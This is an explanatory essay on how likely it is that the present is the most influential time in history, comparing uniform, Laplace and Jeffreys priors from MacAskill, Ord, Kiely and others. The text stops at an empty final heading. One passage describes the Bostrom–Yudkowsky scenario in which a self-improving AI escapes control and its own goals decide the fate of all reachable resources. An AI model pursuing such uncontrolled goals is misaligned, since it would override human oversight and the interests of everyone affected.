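# The probability that we live at the most influential time in history, given forecasts of advanced AI

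## What is being estimated

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that humanity has more influence over its long-term future now than at any other time. The name comes from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". Parfit thought that the world had never changed as fast as in the last two centuries, and that people would soon be able to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He argued that if humanity acted wisely for a few more centuries, it would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and its descendants could spread through the galaxy.

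Parfit had already called the next few centuries the most important in human history in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He went further in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, saying that if no other intelligent beings exist in the observable universe, only humans can start a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and humans could also prevent it from ever beginning. *Hinge of history*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, collects all three statements and lists the philosopher Toby Ord and the philanthropy researcher Holden Karnofsky among those who have since endorsed the hypothesis.

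Parfit asserted the claim in print without arguing for it. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill made it precise in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) by connecting it to the practical question of whether an altruist who cares equally about people at all times should spend money now or invest it so that someone can do more good with it later. Waiting looks attractive because a fund earning a real return of 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return beats the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, the fund's share of that economy grows sevenfold over the same period. Civilisation may last for billions of years, so a delay of two centuries gives up almost none of the future that the money could improve. The case for spending now therefore has to be that opportunities are unusually good today and will not be as good again.

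Probability estimates for versions of the hinge claim range from about one in a million trillion to well above one in ten. They differ partly because people disagree and partly because they were estimating different things.

### Influence

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected (probability-weighted) good that one unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time rather than investing it. MacAskill's earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), expresses the same idea as a choice. One time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living at the first time than to one living at the second, on condition that they use it for direct work. A longtermist is someone for whom the value of an action depends mainly on its effects on the very long-run future. MacAskill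 suggests a megajoule of stored energy as a working unit, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter later.

On this definition, a time when a great deal gets decided can still have low influence. A hunter-gatherer might have had an opportunity to shape the whole future of the species but no means of knowing it. MacAskill calls such a moment pivotal but not influential, because nobody there could have turned resources into expected good. The same could be true now. Suppose a donor today has a 60% chance of picking the right use for some money, a later donor would have an 80% chance, and the right use is worth 1 unit of value while the wrong one is worth nothing. Today's donor should then pass the money on if doing so loses less than 0.2 units of value.

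Crowding has a similar effect. The twentieth century may have mattered more than the seventeenth, but one altruist could perhaps have done more in the seventeenth because only about a fifth as many people were alive. Carl Shulman, a researcher who debated the 2019 post with MacAskill in its comments, wanted separate terms for a century in which much is decided and a century in which an additional dollar does the most good, largely because almost nobody else is trying. Karnofsky's *The Most Important Century* (2021) makes the first kind of claim, that this century's transition could shape stable civilisations across the galaxy for billions of years. One could accept that claim and still think a dollar did more good in 1960.

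Influence depends on what a person could do, so someone who foresaw in 1910 what Hitler would become, and had the chance to steer him away from politics, would have been highly influential even if they didn't act. Influence also varies among people living at the same time. A farmer in the Central African Republic lacks the opportunities open to a rich foundation, so MacAskill prefers, strictly speaking, to rank people at particular times rather than the times alone.

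The definition has two problems. MacAskill wants the probabilities behind "expected good" to be our own, but in the hunter-gatherer example the expected good is low because of the hunter-gatherer's own ignorance. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, describes a fix in which we imagine the past person trying to do as much good as possible, use that person's beliefs to determine which act they choose, and then use present-day beliefs to work out what the act was worth. Mogensen sees no such easy fix for the distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment, while changing a society's values through its religious institutions seems to count as spending. The distinction can't simply be between near and distant payoffs either, since nearly everything a longtermist wants to buy pays off in the distant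 future. Shulman notes that a good share of effective altruist donations goes into building up movements and new research fields, and how influential the present looks will depend on whether one counts those donations as spending or investment.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

The literature moves between these:

- This century is the most influential ever.
- We are among the very most influential people who will ever live (the top million, say) out of an astronomically large total.
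- We are among the very most influential of the people who will live in the next 1,000 years.
- This century is the most influential of all those still to come, itself included.
- A lock-in event happens this century, meaning an event that fixes the broad course of the long-run future. Human extinction counts as one.

If this century is the most influential ever, it is also more influential than any later century, but the reverse does not follow. Shulman finds it plausible that 1960 was a much better time than the present for one extra altruist to work on reducing long-run risks. If so, the twentieth century may have been more influential than the twenty-first, which could still be more influential than any century after it. Mogensen points out that only the comparison with later centuries matters to someone deciding whether to save, because nobody can spend money in the past. The past is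 useful to that person mainly as evidence about the trend.

The 1,000-year version weakens the claim further. If no fund can reliably preserve money for more than a millennium or so, how influential people will be in a million years makes no difference to a donor. MacAskill accepts this and grants that this version is much more plausible at the outset, though not that it is likely. It is also far weaker than Parfit's claim, which was not merely that the next few centuries stand out among the next ten. Another way to weaken the claim is to say only that the present is enormously influential, whether or not it is the most influential time. MacAskill replies that if a later time within donors' reach is even more influential, the money should be saved for then.

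MacAskill's 2020 paper examines the version about the top million people. Since around eight billion people are alive, "we" in this version has to mean something like the people in a position to act on the question. This version also requires that the number of future people be astronomical. Mogensen objects that this changes the subject. Parfit's hinge is a period in which survival is in doubt, and the abstract of *Are we living at the hinge of history?* quotes his remark that what matters most now is to avoid ending human history. But if we knew MacAskill's version to be true, we would know that humanity will last for a very long time, and there would be no urgency about preventing extinction this century. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which someone who fears extinction soon can accept. MacAskill acknowledges the departure,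 and takes Parfit to claim that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, then we are among the most influential people ever. The difference between these versions has a large effect on the starting probability.

In 2019, people discussing the claim about a lock-in event often talked past one another. Ord, commenting on MacAskill's post, worked out a prior for a decisive event this century. MacAskill replied that this was the probability of a different proposition. A lock-in event might be likely even though we can do nothing about it, while people nearer the time could, in which case we should save resources for them. Ord answered that the two propositions are still closely connected, because if we learned that humanity would end next century, it would no longer be surprising for this century or the next to be the most influential. That seems right, but Ord also conceded that the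 inference depends on whether anybody can influence the event, so estimating the probability of lock-in is at most part of estimating the probability of the hinge claim.

### Two views on which the claim would be true

MacAskill describes two views of the present that would support the hinge claim. In the value lock-in view, some technology will soon let the people alive at the time, or the machines they build, keep their values in place indefinitely. In the best-known version, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI system becomes able to improve its own intelligence, each improvement makes the next one easier, and within perhaps days or weeks the system is more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The preferences of whoever controls it, or its own goals if nobody does, then determine what happens to every resource that Earth-originating life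 can reach. MacAskill credits Shulman with a broader version, in which the decisive step is any reliable way to engineer the next generation's motivations, whether through AI, genetic engineering or very advanced brainwashing.

The time of perils view, whose name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is about the risk of extinction. It holds that nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to destroy itself and that engineered pathogens will add to that power. After a few centuries, the danger will pass because wisdom has caught up with technology or because people have settled other planets. The argument requires the danger to be temporary. If the risk keeps rising, later centuries matter more than this one, and if it stays high for good, there is no long future to protect. People must also be able to reduce the risk. One commenter on the 2019 post gave asteroids as an example in which the risk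 itself need not be unusual. Nobody could do anything about asteroids before the twentieth century, and an impact will no longer threaten the species once there are mature space colonies, so only people living in between can make a difference.

AI could bring about either outcome, so forecasts of AI bear on the hinge claim. A timeline forecast gives the probability that AI reaches some milestone by a given date. The milestone that matters most for the hinge claim is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Let T be its arrival by the end of 2050, and p the probability of T. Someone can think p is very high and still reject the hinge claim, because T might not settle the rest of history. The industrial revolution didn't, though it changed nearly everything about how people live. The estimate therefore also needs l, the probability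 that T leads to lock-in if it happens. Even then, it might be that no one now alive can steer the lock-in, or that an altruist in 1960 was better placed to affect it. The last number needed is therefore u, the probability that people alive now are the most influential, given T and lock-in. The product p × l × u is the part of the hinge claim's probability that comes from AI arriving by 2050 and leading to lock-in. Later AI or an engineered pandemic could add to the total.

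### Priors and evidence

Most of the dispute is about how to combine a starting probability, the prior, with evidence. Bayes' rule does this most simply in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a claim has a prior of 1 in 100 and the evidence has a Bayes factor of 10, the prior odds are 1 to 99, the posterior odds are 10 to 99, and the posterior probability is 10/109, or about 9%. An unlikely claim can therefore remain unlikely even after evidence that sounds strong. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 such claims, 10 are true and 990 are false. If the evidence turns up for all 10 true claims, it also turns up for one in ten of the false ones, which makes 99. So 10 of the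 109 claims with the evidence in their favour are true.

(A footnote in MacAskill's paper defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the claim after the evidence divided by the probability of its negation. That is the posterior odds. The calculation in the main text uses the standard meaning.)

MacAskill takes the prior from the self-sampling assumption, a principle that Bostrom named. Under this assumption, before looking at any evidence about yourself, you should reason as if you were a random member of all the people who ever live. The same reasoning works for smaller groups. Your prior for being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland should be 100 out of 5.4 million, or 1 in 54,000, and you would need evidence about how funny you are to move away from it. Mogensen gives the example of a party with 20 guests, four of whom the host secretly admires. A guest who learns only this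 should put the chance of being one of the four at 20%, and the chance of being the one whom the host admires most at 5%.

Influence would work the same way if "most influential" were a property like "funniest", but that is disputed. The comparison is also hard to apply in practice because nobody knows how many people will ever live, whereas Scotland's population and the number of guests at the party are known.

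## Equal chances for every century or person

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill tried to work around this ignorance by estimating how long history will last on average. He ended the calculation a trillion years from now, roughly when stars will stop forming naturally, and gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of surviving until then. A trillion years is 10 billion centuries, and 0.01% of 10 billion is 1 million, so we should expect at least a million more centuries. Only one can be the most influential, so the prior for this century is 1 in 1,000,000. MacAskill thought this was too low in one respect, because each century has fewer people after it than the century before, which makes the last century much less likely to be the most influential than the first. But even if the most influential century must fall in the first tenth of history, the prior is still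 only 1 in 100,000.

The 2020 paper counts people instead of centuries. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. If each century has a billion people, about a tenth of the present level, then 10^16 people are still to come. The Milky Way has around 100 billion stars, and if people settle 0.1% of them, with as many people at each star as on Earth, the total rises to 10^24. The claim is that we are among the million most influential people ever, so the prior is 10^6 / 10^24, or 1 in 10^18. MacAskill compares this to dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only 10^14 people are to come, the prior is 1 in 10^8, about the chance of winning the lottery. MacAskill's argument works with either figure, because it only requires the prior to be astronomically small.

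Ord, who favours a prior that falls over time, challenged MacAskill in the comments on the 2019 post about giving everyone the same chance. MacAskill replied that for any total population, we know that exactly one person is the most influential. The rule also works for groups within larger groups. Your prior for being the funniest person is 1 in 5 million for Scotland, 1 in 65 million for Britain and 1 in 7.5 billion for the world. Each figure follows from the size of the group, so nobody has to decide when the search for the funniest person began.

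### Averaging over possible futures

The 2019 calculation contains a mistake, which William Kiely pointed out in the comments. Let N be the total number of centuries, or of people. The self-sampling assumption gives a prior for each possible value of N:

P(most influential | N = n) = 1/n

Since nobody knows N, we have to multiply each of these by the probability that N takes that value, and add up the results:

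P(most influential) = Σ P(N = n) × 1/n = E(1/N)

The prior is therefore the average of 1/N. MacAskill had calculated 1/E(N), or 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose a species will have either 10 members or 990, with equal probability. The average is 500, so MacAskill's formula gives a prior of 1/500, or 0.2%. But a member has a 50% chance of belonging to the small population, where the chance of being the most influential is 1 in 10, and a 50% chance of belonging to the large one, where it is 1 in 990. The correct prior is 5% plus 0.05%, or 5.05%.

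The mistake can only make the prior too low. The curve of 1/N falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so short histories raise the average more than long ones lower it. In the 2019 calculation, the expected million centuries come entirely from the 0.01% chance of surviving for a trillion years, and MacAskill didn't specify what happens in the other 99.99% of cases. If civilisation lasts exactly 1,000 centuries in all of those cases, the expected number of centuries barely changes, but the prior becomes almost exactly 1 in 1,000. If it lasts only ten centuries, the prior is almost exactly 1 in 10.

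Kiely also noticed that the probabilities in the 2019 calculation can add up to more than 100%. They should total 100%, because one century has to be the most influential. The calculation allows for as many as 10 billion centuries, and if each has a 1 in a million chance, the total is 1,000,000%.

Kiely worked out the correct average probability, in two simple models, that this century is the most influential of those remaining, including itself. In one model, every century carries a 1% risk of extinction, up to a limit of 1,000 centuries. There is a 1% chance that this century is the last, in which case it must be the most influential one left, so this case adds 1%. There is a 0.99% chance that the next century is the last, which gives this century a 1 in 2 chance and adds 0.495%. The case in which the third century is the last adds 0.327%. All the terms add up to 4.65%. More than half of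 this total comes from the first ten terms, although civilisation has less than a 10% chance of ending within ten centuries.

Without the limit of 1,000 centuries, a constant risk r gives a prior of r/(1 − r) × ln(1/r). The table shows the priors this formula gives for other levels of risk.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected centuries, E(N) | 1/E(N) | Correct prior, E(1/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
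| 10% | 10 | 10% | 25.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 4.65% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.69% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 72,000 |

The correction is fairly modest if the risk is constant, but much larger if the danger comes early and then passes, as in the time of perils view. Kiely's other model has a 10% risk of extinction this century, then none until the thousandth century, when civilisation is certain to end. The prior is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000, which is 10.09%. The expected length is about 900 centuries, so the mistaken method gives 0.111%, or 1.11% if only the first tenth of history counts. Both figures are too low, because there is a 10% chance that no later century will exist to be more influential than this one.

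Anyone who puts extinction this century at 10% must therefore give this version of the hinge claim at least 10%. But this century could qualify even if nobody could do much to change the future. If an unstoppable disaster ends history in 2090, this century is the most influential one left. Another commenter similarly argued that short futures in which people can do little score well when centuries are ranked, despite their low expected value. The 10% minimum no longer holds if the comparison includes past centuries. Homo sapiens has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and adding those to Kiely's model gives 0.1 × 1/2,001 + 0.9 × 1/3,000, or about 0.035%.

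Mogensen, who credits Kiely with raising similar points, applies the correction to the claim about the top million people. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × (1 million / 7.7 billion) to the prior, or about 1 in 77,000. This is about 10^13 times MacAskill's figure of 1 in 10^18. Adding more galaxies barely lowers the prior, because it only affects the futures that already contribute almost nothing to it. A prior as low as 1 in 10^18 would require near certainty that extinction isn't coming soon.

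MacAskill could lower the prior by including people who have already died. At least 100 billion people have lived so far, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential people who ever live can't be above 1 in 100,000. Mogensen answers that past people are irrelevant to a donor's choice between spending and saving, and that MacAskill himself believes the present is more influential than any earlier time.

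Vasco Grilo, writing on the EA Forum, uses the average of 1/N to put an upper limit on the prior for this century. Grilo compares periods by their effective computation, meaning computation in brains or machines that affects welfare. Let a be the smallest share of all past and future effective computation that this century could have. Grilo assumes that the true share is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between a and 1, so its average is (1 − a)/ln(1/a). There could be 10^54 future lives, and there will be fewer than 10^10 this century, so a is below 10^-44 and the prior is below 0.987%.

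Nine-tenths of that 0.987% comes from the 1 in 44 chance that this century has more than a tenth of all effective computation there will ever be. The result depends far more on the assumption about factors of ten than on the size of the future. Replacing 10^54 lives with Grilo's more conservative 10^28 only raises the limit to about 2.4%, whereas 1 divided by the average would be about 1 in 10^18.

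The formula 1/E(N) is correct if we add the self-indication assumption, which makes a possible world more probable in proportion to the number of people in it. MacAskill accepts this assumption but points out that the base rate argument can do without it. That is true if we know how large the population is, but the assumption does affect the average over different sizes. In the species with either 10 or 990 members, it means that your existence favours the larger population by 99 to 1. The prior becomes 0.01 × 1/10 + 0.99 × 1/990, which is 0.2%, exactly 1/E(N). The same result holds for any set of population sizes.

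But if you then learn that you are among the first ten members, the two populations become equally probable again, because this was certain in the small one and had a 1 in 99 chance in the large one. Your prior returns to 5.05%. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the same news would make the small population 99 times as probable as the large one and raise the prior to 9.9%. This is the doomsday argument, which takes our early position as evidence that history will be short. We know roughly how many people have lived before us, so MacAskill can't defend the 2019 calculation this way.

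### Centuries or people

The prior also depends heavily on the unit. Over the next 1,000 years, a uniform prior over centuries gives this one a 1 in 10 chance of being the most influential. If 100 billion people live in that period, a uniform prior over people gives each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the million most influential. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, a response to the 2020 paper, uses a third unit. If the right time to spend is a single 20-year window in the next 1,000 years, the chance that we are in it is 1 in 50. The response argues that this is low enough to justify some scepticism, but not overwhelming scepticism.

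Most of the gap between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000 comes from how unusual the most influential people are among their contemporaries, rather than from when they live. With 10 billion people in each century, a million people are 1 in 10,000 of a century's population. If the most influential million all live in the same century, a randomly chosen person has a 1 in 10 chance of living in that century and then a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of the million, which multiplies to 1 in 100,000. A donor doesn't need to guess at the factor of 10,000, because anyone with money to give away, a good education and an interest in the long-run future already knows that they are far from a random draw from their contemporaries.

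It is easy to confuse a person's chance with a century's, as one discussion of MacAskill's argument shows. A commenter assumed that there is a 10% chance that the most influential person ever lives while most of humanity is still on Earth, and that about 100 billion people will have lived by the end of that period. Each of them then has a 1 in a trillion chance of being that person. Shulman replied that the question was about the century, not any one individual, and that about 1 in 13 of all the people so far are alive today. By that count, the same 10% would give the people now alive a combined chance of nearly 1%.

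MacAskill moved from centuries to people partly because a claim about people allows for crowding. He also accepts that giving equal chances to different kinds of things can produce inconsistent answers. If 200 billion people live in the ten centuries starting with this one, and 10 billion of them live in this century, the chance that the most influential person is alive this century is 1 in 10 if we count centuries and 1 in 20 if we count people. MacAskill concludes that we should use such reasoning sparingly, and he prefers to apply it to people because a donor can act on that version.

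I don't think any of this makes 1 in 10^18 wrong as a prior for a randomly chosen person. But weighing that prior against evidence about the century alone would be a mistake, because the two concern different claims.

### Counting only the long futures

MacAskill accepted Kiely's correction. In a reply on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he said he should have used the harmonic mean of the possible populations, which is equivalent to averaging 1/N, and that this brings the prior close to its value in a world with a small population. But he added that being the most influential person matters much less in a small world than in a large one. The argument should therefore have first assumed a large future, since those are the futures in which a longtermist's actions matter, and then given everyone in it an equal chance of being the most influential.

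MacAskill made the change explicit in a note added to the post in March 2020. The prior that this century is the most influential is 1/n, conditional on civilisation lasting n centuries. The overall prior depends on how long we expect civilisation to last, but MacAskill sets that question aside and considers the combined claim that this is both the most influential century and one with an enormous future ahead of it. The value lock-in and time of perils views both make the combined claim fairly probable, because they imply that it will probably be true if we act wisely this century.

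In Kiely's second model, 10 percentage points of the 10.09% come from the possibility that history ends this century, and 0.09 from the possibility that it lasts for 1,000 centuries. Only the 0.09 counts toward the combined claim. More generally, if "enormous" means at least a million centuries, the combined claim can't have a prior above 1 in a million, however likely extinction is. So the correction to the average no longer helps the hinge claim, and the question is whether MacAskill is justified in leaving out the short futures.

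Mogensen thinks that leaving out short futures changes the question. The alternative version requires only an astronomical *expected* population, so it includes short futures again, and the prior goes back up by thirteen orders of magnitude.

Kiely's reply was about what a donor should do. Civilisation may soon face a challenge, such as handing over control to a benevolent AI, after which it will almost inevitably flourish for billions of years. If it fails, it will soon die out. People who fail will have lived in a world with a small total population, though they had the power to make it a large one. Suppose civilisation has a 50% chance of getting through and extra spending would raise this to 51%. A donor who considers only the large futures assumes that civilisation gets through, and so ignores the risk that the money was meant to reduce.

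That seems right as advice to donors, but the low prior is still a problem for the time of perils view. Someone who holds that view and thinks civilisation has a 50% chance of surviving gives the combined claim a probability of roughly 50%. Under the self-sampling assumption, that claim has a prior of less than 1 in a million, so they need either very strong evidence or a reason to reject the prior.

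### Whether the prior proves too much

Ord offered such a reason in the comments on the 2019 post, based on the connection he saw between lock-in and influence. If a uniform prior makes an influential century almost impossible, it must also make extinction or permanent lock-in next century almost impossible, and Ord thought both would remain so even after considering the evidence. He compared this to Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who claims to know which of two theories about the universe is true by counting the observers each one predicts, before physicists have done the experiment. Ord found the 2019 calculation especially suspicious because its low prior comes from an assumption about how long we will last, and that assumption is compatible with a 50% chance of extinction in the next century. He didn't regard the objection as decisive.

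*Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* lists the same possible reply to MacAskill, which is to treat the prior's tiny probability for the time of perils and value lock-in views as evidence against the prior. The author is unsure about this reply but is sympathetic to spreading confidence over several priors, which would also make the starting probability less extreme.

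In 2020, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris quantified the objection. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting for 10 billion centuries, as in the 2019 calculation, and every century is equally dangerous, then the risk of extinction per century, r, must satisfy (1 − r)^10,000,000,000 = 0.0001. That makes r about 0.00000009%, or roughly 1 in a billion. Shlegeris doubted that MacAskill believed the risk was so low.

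The risk can vary between centuries, but very few centuries can have a risk as high as 0.1%. Civilisation has a 99.9% chance of surviving a century with that risk, and 0.999 multiplied by itself 9,200 times is about 0.0001. At most 9,200 of the 10 billion centuries can therefore be that dangerous, or about 1 in a million. So someone who starts with these assumptions and puts the risk this century at 0.1% has already accepted that we live in a one-in-a-million century. Shlegeris couldn't see why the evidence would be strong enough to justify that conclusion but not a more extreme one.

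Shlegeris would start from present dangers, because we know more about them than about whether civilisation will last for a trillion years. If nuclear weapons alone carry a risk of 0.1% per century, and no century is special, then humanity probably won't last for much more than 1,000 centuries. The uniform prior would then be a reason to expect a short future, whereas the 2019 calculation assumes a long future, which makes the present look safe.

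MacAskill replied that the corrected argument makes no claim about how likely a long future is. Shlegeris agreed that the March 2020 note had already dealt with this objection, and withdrew it while standing by the others. MacAskill also rejected the choice between almost no risk and almost no future. The prior is compatible with several other possibilities:

- The risk is higher now than it will be later, but also harder to prevent.
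- People in the future will have ways of affecting just as much value that don't involve extinction.
- Most value doesn't lie in the future at all.

He said it would be strange to put nearly all the weight on a short future when there are so many other ways we could fail to be the most influential. Thinking about the prior had also lowered his estimate of existential risk. He no longer believed that the risk from nuclear war this century was as high as 0.1%, and he thought longtermists had sometimes overstated their case.

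These replies work only because influence depends on what people can do. Another participant pointed out that MacAskill's argument seems to apply equally well to the claim that this century has the highest extinction risk, whether or not anyone can prevent it. If civilisation lasts n centuries, the uniform prior for that claim is also 1/n, regardless of whether later people will be better at preventing disasters. MacAskill would have to either explain why equal chances are right for influence but not for danger, or accept that anyone who expects a vast future should start out nearly certain that some other century is more dangerous than this one.

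Shlegeris still objected that MacAskill had misidentified what is surprising. If about 10% of all the humans who have lived so far are alive today, being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion humans. Anyone who demands extraordinary evidence for the first claim should demand nearly as much for the second, which most people accept without question. On this view, the low prior is mainly a reason to doubt that we are early, either because the future will be short or because we live in a simulation. If we really are early, it isn't so strange that we are influential, because a single disaster can wipe out a species confined to one planet but not one that has spread across the universe.

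MacAskill agreed that our early position calls for a very large update, but not one large enough to settle whether to spend this century or save for a later one. If being early mattered that much, he argued, hunter-gatherers and medieval farmers could have done even more direct good than we can. He thought that selling a bag of oats today and spending the money would do more good than giving the bag to an altruist in one of those periods. Another commenter was less sure, because a 50 kg bag sells for £6 today, at £120 a tonne, and was worth much more in relative terms in the Middle Ages. The commenter added that a medieval altruist might have been the first person to write down the case for animal welfare.

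## Priors that favour early times

Ord agreed with MacAskill that no available evidence could overcome a prior as low as one in a million, but he thought the prior was wrong. In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he argued that when a range has a beginning but no known end, a prior should give less probability to points further along it. A uniform prior needs an end point, so its result depends on a fairly arbitrary choice of date, such as when stars stop forming.

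Ord's other reason was pre-emption, meaning that an early extinction or lock-in event rules out later ones. Suppose each century carries a 1% chance of lock-in if it hasn't happened yet. The chance that lock-in happens in a particular century then falls from 1% for the first to 0.37% for the 101st, because there is a 63% chance that it has already happened by then. If the risk is known and constant, the probability that the event first occurs in a given century falls exponentially over time.

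### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior

Nobody knows the risk per century. Call it q, and suppose that at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given q, the chance of n centuries without a decisive event is (1 − q)^n. Averaging over all the values of q gives

P(no event in n centuries) = ∫₀¹ (1 − q)^n dq = 1/(n + 1)

By the same formula, the chance of n + 1 quiet centuries is 1/(n + 2). So if n centuries have been quiet, the next one is quiet too with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), and

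P(event next century | n quiet centuries) = 1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. The chance of an event in the next century falls as centuries pass without one, because each is evidence that q is small. After n such centuries, this chance falls roughly as 1/n, which is slower than in the exponential case. The probability that the *first* event comes in century n falls roughly as 1/n².

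Ord thinks that risks close to 0 or 1 are more likely than risks in between, so he prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. Both this prior and Laplace's are Beta distributions, which have two parameters, a and b. After n quiet centuries, the average value of q is a/(a + b + n). Laplace's prior has a = b = 1. The Jeffreys prior has a = b = 1/2, so the average is 1/(2n + 2).

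If none of the roughly 2,000 centuries of Homo sapiens contained a decisive event, the chance of one this century is 1 in 2,002 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,002 by the Jeffreys prior. Ord rounds these to 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, since the extra 2 comes only from dividing time into centuries instead of treating it as continuous.

He also said that his model gives each order of magnitude of time the same chance of containing the event, which he found more intuitive than giving each century the same chance. This is true only if each chance is conditional on the event not having happened earlier. Under Laplace's rule, that conditional chance is about 90% for centuries 11 to 100 and about 90% for centuries 101 to 1,000. The unconditional chances are 91% for the first ten centuries, 8% for the next 90, and 0.9% for the 900 after those.

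### Counting lives instead of years

Ord considers measuring time by completed lifetimes instead of seconds, which raises the probabilities sharply. He estimated that about 1 in 20 of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, which makes the coming century about a twentieth of human history instead of a two-thousandth. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 20 chance of a decisive event in that century, and the Jeffreys prior gives 1 in 40.

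Raising a prior of 5% to 10% takes a Bayes factor of only about 2, and raising one of 2.5% to 10% takes a factor of about 4. Ord concluded that MacAskill's argument works only for someone firmly committed to a uniform prior. Even a 10% weight on Ord's prior contributes half a percentage point, far more than MacAskill's entire figure.

Ord's rule depends on how much human experience the coming century will add. One commenter instead used the share of all years ever lived that belongs to people now alive, which is about a seventh, and got a prior of 1/7 to 1/14. That share is large because populations were small for so long and people now live longer, but the coming century will add more experience than the living have accumulated so far. If, for example, the eight billion people now alive are 30 years old on average, they have lived 240 billion years between them, and the total for all of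 history is about 1.7 trillion. A century with eight billion people adds another 0.8 trillion. Laplace's rule then gives 0.8/2.5, or about 32%, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 18%.

The same rule can give anything from 1 in 4,000 to almost 1 in 3, depending on the clock. Counting people has some merit, since more people means more chances for somebody to do something decisive. But there is no similar argument that a person's fiftieth year adds as much risk as their first.

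### MacAskill's objections

MacAskill accepted that there is a strong case for counting people or person-years, but he didn't accept the rest of the argument. He found three claims extraordinary: that almost everything about the universe's fate is decided at one time, that this time is roughly now, and that hardly anyone has noticed. A prior that made all three unsurprising seemed to him like a trick.

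He began by applying Laplace's rule to similar claims. With n = 0, the rule gives 1/2, so the first person ever to live should be 50% confident of being the strongest person who will ever live, even if they know that billions will follow. Another commenter added that the rule would give very strange estimates for the hottest day on Earth or the year with the most supernovas. Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for such things when the total population is known. He would use it when the population is radically uncertain, because the first person is then much more likely to be the strongest than the thousandth, who will probably never exist. He would also use it when one occurrence prevents later ones, which is true of a permanent lock-in but not of being the strongest person so far.

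The choice of starting date is a more serious problem. MacAskill asked whether the count should begin with the information age, the industrial revolution, civilisation, Homo sapiens, the genus Homo or mammals. The table shows the results for five of these, using rough dates.

| Start of the count | Quiet centuries | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | 3 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 8 |
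| Civilisation | 50 | 1 in 52 | 1 in 102 |
| Homo sapiens | 2,000 | 1 in 2,002 | 1 in 4,002 |
| Genus Homo | 25,000 | 1 in 25,002 | 1 in 50,002 |
| Mammals | 2,000,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 4 million |

Ord admitted that a vague starting point is a problem for the rule, but said it matters much less when we count lives, because so few people lived in the distant past. Counting lives deals with the earlier starting dates but helps less with the later ones, because a count that begins with the industrial revolution leaves out most people who have ever lived. Another commenter pointed out that a uniform prior needs both a start and an end, so a rule that needs only a start is still an improvement.

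MacAskill's next objection was that the probabilities don't add up to 1. Suppose you are the first person and you know that there will be three people in all. The first has a 1/2 chance of being the most influential. If it isn't the first, the second has a 1/3 chance, and if it is neither of them, the third has a 1/4 chance:

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 = 3/4

But the three figures total only 3/4, and one of the three has to be the most influential. Ord's reply about known populations covers this example too. The missing 1/4 is the chance that the event never happens, which makes sense for lock-in but not for a superlative such as "most influential". Scaling the figures up to total 1 would give 2/3, 2/9 and 1/9, but it wouldn't help with the example of the strongest person, because the first person in a population of a billion would still have a 50% chance of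 being the strongest.

MacAskill was less confident about a further worry, that the rule gives inconsistent probabilities. It gives the same probability to this century locking in each of hedonistic utilitarian, preference utilitarian, Kantian and fascist values as it gives to this century locking in values of any kind, because none of these has happened yet. If that probability is 5%, the four specific outcomes add up to 20%, although the general claim that includes them has only 5%. With enough rival value systems, some lock-in this century would seem almost certain.

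Ord agreed that this was a problem and suggested asking, for each type of event, how many centuries, h, would originally have had an even chance of containing it. The chance of t centuries passing without the event is then h/(h + t), and the chance of it happening in the next century after that is 1/(h + t + 1). Setting h = 1 gives Laplace's rule again, while a less likely event gets a larger h. The rule then only updates an earlier estimate as time passes without the event, and no longer treats all possibilities alike. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because for any h the chance that the event never happens approaches zero over time. Every rival lock-in would therefore be certain to happen eventually, though at most one can. It is simpler to apply the rule to lock-in in general and then divide the resulting probability among the different kinds.

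Kiely raised the last problem when he asked how likely it is, under Ord's prior, that the most influential century is already over. Ord answered that it is quite likely. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event is only 1 in 2,001. Ord admitted that this counts against the prior, though he didn't think it quite ruled the prior out. The uniform prior doesn't have this problem, and the Jeffreys prior has a milder version of it, with about a 1 in 79 chance of 2,000 centuries without the event.

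### Letting the past choose the prior

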